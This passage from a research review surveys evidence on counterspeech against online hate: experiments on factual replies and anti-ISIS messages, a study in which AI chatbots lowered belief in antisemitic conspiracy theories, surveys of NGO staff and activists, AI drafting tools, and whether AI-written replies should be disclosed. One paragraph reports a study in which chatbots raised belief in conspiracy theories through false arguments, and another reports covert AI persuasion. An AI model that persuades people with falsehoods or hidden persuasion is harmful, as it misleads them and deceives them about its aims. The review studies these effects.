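The researchers asked participants in this experiment whether the reply had defended Muslims, and most agreed that it had, somewhat more so when Malik wrote it. They did not ask whether participants felt supported, so Chung and colleagues go further than the data when they summarise the experiment as showing that factual replies support the targets of hate. The researchers recommend that later studies ask this, and they suspect that one reply is too few to make anyone feel safer. That would be worth testing because organised groups such as #iamhere write many replies at once.

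People also don't always do what they say they would do. In *Pay it Forward?*, Obermaier and Schmid (2026) have since run two experiments on whether bystanders actually intervene. The experiments compare hate against a profession with hate against a minority, and platforms where users support one another with platforms where they don't.

### Messages against extremist propaganda

Two other experiments tested messages against violent extremism, which resemble counterspeech but usually answer an ideology instead of a particular post. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the content or the source of such a message matters more. The study randomly assigned 886 American Muslims to read either one of nine short messages against the terrorist group ISIS or a neutral text about political systems. The messages combined three sources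 (the US government, an imam and an ISIS defector) with three kinds of content. The social message described the suffering ISIS had caused, the political one called its leaders liars who want power, and the religious one quoted the Quran.

Overall, the messages slightly reduced support for ISIS (p = 0.043). Content seemed to matter more than source, since the gap between the best and worst content was more than twice the gap between the best and worst source. Political messages worked best, and religious ones had no significant effect. Individually, only two of the nine messages did significantly better than the neutral text. The defector's political message lowered support by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and the imam's social message lowered it by 0.49.

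The paper's best-known claim is that the messages backfired among the people they were meant for. Bélanger and colleagues measured "need for closure", a desire for firm answers and a dislike of uncertainty, which earlier research had linked to extremism. People with a high need for closure supported ISIS more than people with a low need after five of the nine messages, including all three religious ones, but not after the neutral text. The team attributes this to reactance, which surveys of counterspeech also use to explain why a reply can provoke more hate.

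But the same pattern would appear if a message reduced support among people with a low need for closure and left the others unchanged. To show a backfire, the researchers would have to compare people with a high need for closure who read the message with similar people who read the neutral text. The tests they describe instead compare people with high and low needs for closure within each group. It is therefore safer to conclude that the message did not help the people most at risk than that it made them worse.

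The sample also raises doubts. Nearly half the participants had a postgraduate degree, and more educated participants expressed more support for ISIS. Average support was 3.03 out of 7, on a scale that included the item "I would consider joining this group". That is surprisingly high for an online survey panel, and some participants may have clicked through without reading.

Chung and colleagues report a contrasting result from an experiment on Facebook. Saltman and colleagues (2021) found that counterspeech worked only for the higher-risk people in their target groups, and they saw no sign of increased radicalisation.

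Chung and colleagues also describe an experiment by Carthy and Sarma (2021), who measured how legitimate people considered violence after different kinds of counter-narrative. Correcting the false claims in extremist rhetoric led to greater acceptance of violence. Having participants argue against the rhetoric themselves was the most effective approach. Counter-narratives worked better on people already inclined to reflect.

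The review gives no figures for these effects, so they may be small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who accept a correction also give up the conclusion. Someone can concede that a statistic about immigrants is wrong and still think attacks on them are justified. The success of the other approach suggests that writing counterspeech may strengthen the writer's own resistance to hate, a benefit that studies of perpetrators cannot detect.

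### Talking people out of antisemitic conspiracy theories

Facts did much better in a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. The ADL's press release, *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), describes the researchers as independent. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked 2,432 American adults to rate six such theories from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The 1,224 people (about half) who rated at least one theory above 50 took part in the experiment.

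Each participant described the belief and the evidence for it in their own words. Software condensed this into a statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- The first group discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to change their mind, mostly with facts and without scolding.
- The second group talked to Claude about working from home.
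- The third group had the same conversation about working from home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

The debunking conversation reduced confidence by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home, a fall of 16%. The warning without evidence reduced it by only about 4 points. The debunking conversation was less effective for people who believed most strongly in the six theories as a whole.

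Participants also rated how favourably they viewed Jews. The ratings did not change significantly in the sample as a whole, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, they rose by 7.3 points, or 25%, compared with the control group. This suggests that false beliefs are one cause of the prejudice and not merely an excuse for it.

Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 participants answered the questions again. About half of the effect on belief remained by the researchers' measure, which relates each person's immediate change to their later one. In the debunking group, average confidence fell from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it and was 70 at the follow-up, so most of the drop lasted. The effect shrank mainly because confidence also fell in the control group. The improvement in attitudes towards Jews is less certain, because when the researchers compared the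 groups directly at the follow-up, they found no significant difference among people who had started with an unfavourable view.

Chatbots can also use persuasion to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots that argued for the theory raised belief in it substantially, just as chatbots that argued against it lowered belief. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, which suggests that much of its persuasive effect came from false arguments.

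Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much persuasion depends on whether the conversation happens at all. In their experiment with 3,160 people, one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved support by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly inserted arguments moved it by 1 point. Four in ten people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income.

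### From a private conversation to a public reply

The people in the study by Rabb and colleagues had signed up for a survey and shared their beliefs when asked. Someone who publicly posts "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us" has not asked to be corrected, and most such people may never agree to the kind of conversation that worked in the study. Only about 12% of the Reddit users whom Foote and colleagues invited agreed to talk to a chatbot. Rabb and colleagues call willingness to engage the central challenge. They suggest building debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, or having people whom believers trust recommend them.

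A private conversation also lets the chatbot find out which reasons it has to answer. Participants' reasons varied widely. Of the claims they made in support of the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the American population, 60% were each made by only one participant. Someone replying publicly to the post about immigrants has to guess whether its author is thinking of a burglary, a newspaper story or a housing queue. Public replies also have little room for evidence. Costello and colleagues report evidence that language models persuade by supplying a lot of relevant information, which is hard to do in the 30 to 40 words of the tailored replies that Bär and colleagues tested on X. Those replies may have failed partly because they referred to the post without offering any evidence against it.

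In a survey, people can lower their rating from 82 to 67 without anyone seeing them back down, but on a platform, friends and allies may be watching, and admitting a mistake can do a person more harm than repeating it. A private exchange has the same drawback here as in Megan Phelps-Roper's case, since bystanders and targets don't see it.

The two kinds of study also measure different outcomes, belief and posting. After the debunking conversation, the average participant still thought the theory more likely true than false. A 15-point drop in confidence is a large effect for a short conversation, but it may not stop people from posting. Foote and colleagues' chatbot conversations did not significantly change what people posted, but that chatbot discussed online conduct and did not try to refute particular beliefs. A more direct test of whether debunking changes posting would be to offer fact-based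 conversations to people who had just posted a conspiracy theory and then follow their posts.

Some conclusions carry over. The results weaken a common argument against factual replies, that people with entrenched views always fit new facts to their old conclusions. Some do change their minds when they are willing to listen and someone answers their actual reasons. The weak effect of the bare warning also fits the result on Twitter, where expressing disapproval did not significantly increase deletions. The size and duration of the effect of factual replies don't carry over, because both depend on a conversation that most perpetrators won't have.

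Findings from private conversations may apply better to bystanders than to perpetrators. Like Costello and colleagues' participants, many bystanders are undecided and have no public statement to defend. In that study, people wrote considerably better mock social media posts after talking to a debunking chatbot, so a private conversation may improve what someone later says in public. But bystanders usually only read the exchange, and reading somebody else's argument may persuade them less than having their own reasons answered.

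The experiments by Obermaier and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are closer to a real platform in this respect, since their participants read replies addressed to somebody else. But the researchers showed the reply to every participant. On a real platform, a reply that lowers the wish to hit back helps only the people who scroll far enough to see it.

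## What practitioners and users say about automated replies

In the experiments, researchers chose the hateful posts and decided what the replies would say. Someone who answers hate speech on a real platform must make these decisions alone, often quickly and at some personal risk. Researchers have asked NGO staff, activists and ordinary users how they decide, why they often stay silent, and what they would want software to do.

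### What five organisations ask about a post

Dinkar and colleagues, whose review showed that computer scientists seldom involve the people affected by hate, also held focus groups with five British organisations that deal with online gender-based violence. One is a coalition that lobbies the government, one focuses on abuse of Black women, and one supports Muslim and minority ethnic women. The other two are Scottish Women's Aid, which advises victims of domestic abuse, and a small rural centre. A group of young survivors from the centre took part. The researchers brought real hateful posts, mostly from X, and took notes while participants discussed how best to respond.

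Participants wanted to know a good deal about a post before they chose a reply.

| What they asked | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How old is the post? | A reply to an old post can bring it new attention |
| How many people have seen and shared it? | The good a reply might do has to outweigh the danger to the person who sends it |
| How many followers does the author have? | A widely followed account and a young person at risk of radicalisation need different replies |
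| How well does the author know the target? | In small communities an abuser often knows the woman and spreads lies or private images to isolate her |

Participants from two of the organisations favoured sarcasm or shaming when the author had a large following. They preferred a kinder question when the author was a young person without a large following, such as "What if this was your sister?", because it might make him think. Another organisation pointed out that there is little educational material for young men who feel alienated.

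A program like FIRE, which works from the text of the post, cannot answer any of the questions in the table. The platform could answer most of them, though it may not know whether the author and the target have met.

The advice on tone is plausible but untested, because none of the field experiments varied the reply according to how many followers the author had. It fits with how poorly X Premium users responded to empathetic replies. But if someone replies sarcastically to a popular account, its followers may turn on them.

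Dinkar and colleagues found the organisations through their own contacts, and all five work on the same kind of abuse. Groups that support refugees or disabled people might ask different questions.

### Why people stay silent

In *Behind the Counter*, Ping, Kumar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 458 American adults, who each wrote replies to three hateful posts and then answered questions about how often they reply to hate online and why. People who had been targets of online hate replied more often than others, especially if they wanted to confront the author or vent. People who had never been targets were more likely to reply if they wanted to show that they stood for inclusion. A general dislike of conversations on social media was the strongest deterrent.

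Women, younger people and people with more education were more afraid of exposure, retaliation and harassment. But fear was not significantly related to how often people replied after the researchers controlled for other factors. Software that hides the sender might therefore ease these fears without producing many more replies.

In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 342 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, almost all in the United States. The 330 who had seen hate speech online chose one or more reasons why they sometimes did not respond to it.

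| Reason for not replying | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A reply would have no impact | 73% |
| People might get angry or send threats | 31% |
| They did not know what to say | 22% |
| They did not have enough time | 21% |
| They did not know how to put it | 17% |

A program that writes replies addresses only the last three reasons directly. It does nothing to resolve by far the most common doubt, which was whether replying is worthwhile.

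Mun and colleagues also interviewed ten activists from six countries, recruited through an NGO, who had answered hate systematically for between two and ten years. One spent up to two hours looking for suitable comment threads. Some wanted software to find hate speech for them but wanted to control everything after that. Survey participants were more willing to let software do the whole job, and one wanted a program that would also answer abusive replies.

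In written answers to the survey by Ping and colleagues, 71.7% of people gave reasons against using a tool like ChatGPT to write counterspeech and 38.5% gave reasons for it, so some gave both. The most common objection, from 33%, was that it would be inauthentic or unethical, and 26% said that a machine lacks human feeling. The most common argument in favour, from 24.7%, was that it saves time. People who felt unable to write a good reply were more willing to use AI, and people who had been targets of hate were less willing. A drafting tool may therefore appeal least to the people who reply most often.

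These attitudes may have changed, because the surveys date from 2023 or early 2024 and many more people have used chatbots since. Ping and colleagues found that people who had already used ChatGPT were more open to using it for this purpose.

### Two trials of drafting help

Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, tested a suggestion tool with 112 operators, mostly trained volunteers, at three NGOs in Britain, France and Italy. All of them used a website that tracked anti-Muslim hashtags on Twitter, and the researchers randomly chose 62 to also receive suggested replies. When an operator entered a hateful message, the tool compared its words with those in the CONAN dataset, which pairs hateful messages with replies, and displayed the replies from the four closest pairs. The operator could edit one or write a new reply.

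Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a browser extension that requires users to enter their own ideas first. Llama 3.3 then turns these ideas into three drafts, which users can edit. Ten people answered three hateful posts without help, then answered the same posts with the extension.

| | NGO trial | Browser extension |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 112 operators, 62 of them with suggestions | Ten adults, seven of whom had never written counterspeech |
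| Suggestions | Replies that NGO staff had already written | New drafts from a language model |
| Average time without suggestions | About 8 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Average time with suggestions | 2.1 to 5.0 minutes, depending on the country and whether operators edited a suggestion | 3.9 minutes |

The tool halved the time in one trial, while the extension lengthened it by 54% in the other. The most likely explanation is that the two groups did different work without help. The operators' eight minutes included searching for evidence and planning an argument, which suggestions can shorten. Schmidt and Koch's participants could simply type what they thought, so the extension added the work of comparing drafts. Practice should have made them faster the second time, so the order of the tasks probably doesn't explain the extra minute or so.

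The large time saving in the NGO trial is less certain than it appears, because random assignment applied to the questionnaires about the website, while the eight-minute figure came from separate writing sessions. Operators edited a suggestion in 999 cases and wrote a new reply in 335, but they changed the suggestions so much that editing was about as much work as rewriting. The tool seems to have given them ideas more than finished text. They advised against posting suggestions word for word, and several considered the tool most useful for beginners.

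Participants in the browser study rated one another's replies, and the replies written with help scored higher on all five qualities, particularly empathy (3.98 out of 5, up from 3.11). However, the raters agreed very little, and practice may have improved the replies written with help, which came second. Nobody posted any replies, but four people became more willing to do so under their own names, two became less willing and four did not change.

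*Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) describes a third system, CounterQuill, in which users learn about hate speech and counterspeech, then collect ideas, and then write with the AI. This suits people who don't know what to say, but the lesson makes it less practical for people who already lack time to reply.

### What small samples can support

The ten activists had all kept going for years, so their experience may not explain why others give up. Schmidt and Koch recruited their ten participants through personal and professional networks. Even the larger surveys relied on paid online respondents, whose reports of what they do or would do may differ from their behaviour.

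Such samples are useful for finding considerations that researchers had overlooked. One organisation's experience of abusers who know their victims is enough to show that a reply system should allow for them, but not how common they are. A participant's confidence in a reply also doesn't show that it would work. The studies can therefore suggest questions for anyone designing a reply system, but the field experiments remain better evidence for answering them.

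### One post: whether to answer, and whom

Bonaldi and colleagues quote a post from Multi-Target CONAN that begins "Women are basically childlike, they remain this way most of their lives" and goes on to blame women for ruining patriarchal civilisations. Suppose somebody posts it under a local newspaper's story about a woman running for mayor.

The focus groups would advise against replying to a two-year-old post that hardly anyone has seen. If a post is an hour old and its comment section is busy, many people will read it anyway, and a reply might reach them. Some users object to replying even then. A participant in the survey by Mun and colleagues didn't want to "engage & help the comment have more impact", because platforms tend to promote posts that attract comments. The #iamhere groups take the opposite view and comment in large numbers.

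The experiments don't settle this disagreement. The Polish one counted likes per view, which cannot show whether a reply brought a tweet more viewers. A platform could keep opposing replies from spreading a post by ignoring them when it decides how widely to show the post. Volunteers can't control that, so they can only choose recent posts that already have an audience. Software may help them choose. Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* that language models can reliably rate the quality of online debates, and they suggest using the ratings to direct counterspeech to particular discussions.

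Practitioners also have to decide whom a reply should address. Participants from one organisation wanted a single reply to shut down the perpetrator, support the target and educate bystanders. Some charities have strict rules against engaging with perpetrators. These rules protect staff, but they also prevent them from asking a young man at risk a gentle question.

How to respond to the post about women could depend on how many followers its author has. If he is a schoolboy with 40, it makes sense to write to him, perhaps privately. If he is a commentator with 200,000, a reply is unlikely to change his mind but could show the candidate and other readers that somebody disagrees.

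### What to say

The dataset's reply to this post first says that without softness and emotions there would be only brutality and cruelty. This defends softness but partly accepts that it is a female trait. The next sentence corrects this impression by saying that not all women are soft and that many men are. It ends by arguing that such ideas maintain patriarchal norms, which oppress both sexes.

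That ending might please a reader who already agrees. Focus group participants from one organisation were wary of bots that repeat what hostile readers mock as "feminazi" talking points, and thought a humorous bot would do better. A shorter reply for the commentator's audience might be, "She has run a hospital for ten years. What have you run?" This reply makes a claim about the candidate's record, so someone needs to check it first.

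Writers disagree about how gentle a reply should be. Schmidt and Koch's extension prioritized empathy over the user's instructions, so requests for a sarcastic or judgmental reply often had little effect. One participant objected to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from," saying, "No, I don't understand." Some participants from the attacked group found such phrases inauthentic or dismissive of their feelings. Others welcomed the restraint, including one who worried that angry replies might reflect badly on the group.

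A drafting tool could let the writer choose between several non-abusive tones, as Schmidt and Koch recommend. A fully automatic system would have to select the tone itself, with no writer whose anger the reply might express or suppress.

In a survey by Mun and colleagues, 66% of users liked the idea of a bot that provides relevant facts, and 58% thought a tool that suggests facts would be useful. But the post about women makes no specific claim that a search could refute, and a statistic about women's education would give its author something new to dispute.

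### Who sends it

Trained NGO operators mostly reply from fake profiles, for their own safety. Activists who use their real names may limit what they say because of the danger. One told Mun and colleagues, "The less I say, the less room I give people to attack." A bot could receive the abuse instead, since it has no home address and cannot become depressed.

The activists mainly objected that a reply matters because a person chose to make it. One compared automatic counterspeech to watching robots fight. Another expected it to end up like online petitions, which became so common that people sign one and feel they have done their part. A survey participant imagined two AI tools answering each other indefinitely. But an organised attack by hundreds of accounts can overwhelm a few volunteers, and Dinkar and colleagues suggest that the number of replies may then matter more than their quality.

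A tool that drafts replies for a person to post keeps that person responsible for the reply and lets them catch mistakes. A fully automatic system would have posted the GPT-4 replies that human reviewers rejected in the Polish experiment, many of them under harmless tweets. But with a drafting tool, the user still faces the danger of posting the reply.

If a bot replies, its designers have to decide whether it should seem male, female or neither. The young survivors at the rural centre agreed it should not seem female, because perpetrators would ignore or belittle a female bot's replies. Some thought a male persona would be more credible to the men it addressed, and others wanted a neutral one. Dinkar and colleagues note that neutrality is hard to achieve, since people assign a gender even to machines that show hardly any sign of one.

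Munger's experiment suggests that the sender's apparent identity can matter, but he did not vary gender. Using a male voice because men won't listen to a woman would also give in to the prejudice the reply is meant to oppose. It would be a particularly poor choice under a post that calls women childlike.

### Saying that a machine wrote it

The same young survivors all agreed that a bot should make clear that its replies are artificial. Mun and colleagues also recommend that bots disclose this, but find it less clear how much people should disclose when AI only helped them write.

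The argument against disclosing that a reply was written by AI is that the label may weaken it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, the label reduced persuasiveness very little when the message matched the reader's personality. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

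Hiding the use of AI has drawbacks as well. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) found that both people and simple classifiers could easily tell generated counterspeech from human replies. Text from newer models may be harder to spot, but readers will still have suspicions. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge arguments, some participants suspected that AI had written comments labelled as human because the writing seemed too polished. Asked which sources they preferred, participants ranked human writers first, humans with AI help second, AI alone third and comments with no disclosure last.

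Readers who discover an undisclosed bot may come to distrust honest counterspeakers too. One activist told Mun and colleagues that a reply "loses all credibility" once people realise that it is automated. None of these studies tested a labelled and an unlabelled reply on someone who had just posted hate, so it is unknown whether disclosure makes replies less effective with perpetrators. The ranking in *Label Over Logic?* is a good reason to disclose to bystanders, who decide whether to trust what they read in a thread.

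Opinions vary on what a person who uses a drafting tool owes readers. A participant in the survey by Ping and colleagues said that posting ChatGPT's words as one's own is lying. One of Schmidt and Koch's participants felt fully responsible for a reply because the idea was their own, although the model had written most of the sentences. Researchers have begun to measure this sense of ownership. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), participants rated how much their final reply reflected their genuine thoughts and tone. A short note such as "written with AI help" would probably have little downside, since that description came close to the top of the ranking.

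### When to report instead

Many users already combine responses. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, 72% of the people who had acted against hate speech had commented, 70% had downvoted or disliked a post, and 49% had reported one. Some wanted software that would detect and report posts automatically. Detectors are so imprecise on ordinary posts that most of these reports would waste moderators' time.

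The post about women contains no threat or call for violence, so it may be legal, and reporting it might achieve little. Dinkar and colleagues recommend that datasets record whether a post contains illegal language, and that developers work with local organisations to collect sources of support for targets. A system with this information could send illegal posts to a person for reporting and include a helpline number in replies to legal ones.

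The decision changes if the author knows the candidate and, for example, adds her home address or a private photograph. A public reply could lead more people to the post, and even an excellent argument about women's abilities would not protect her. It is better to report the post, save a copy as evidence and contact her privately.
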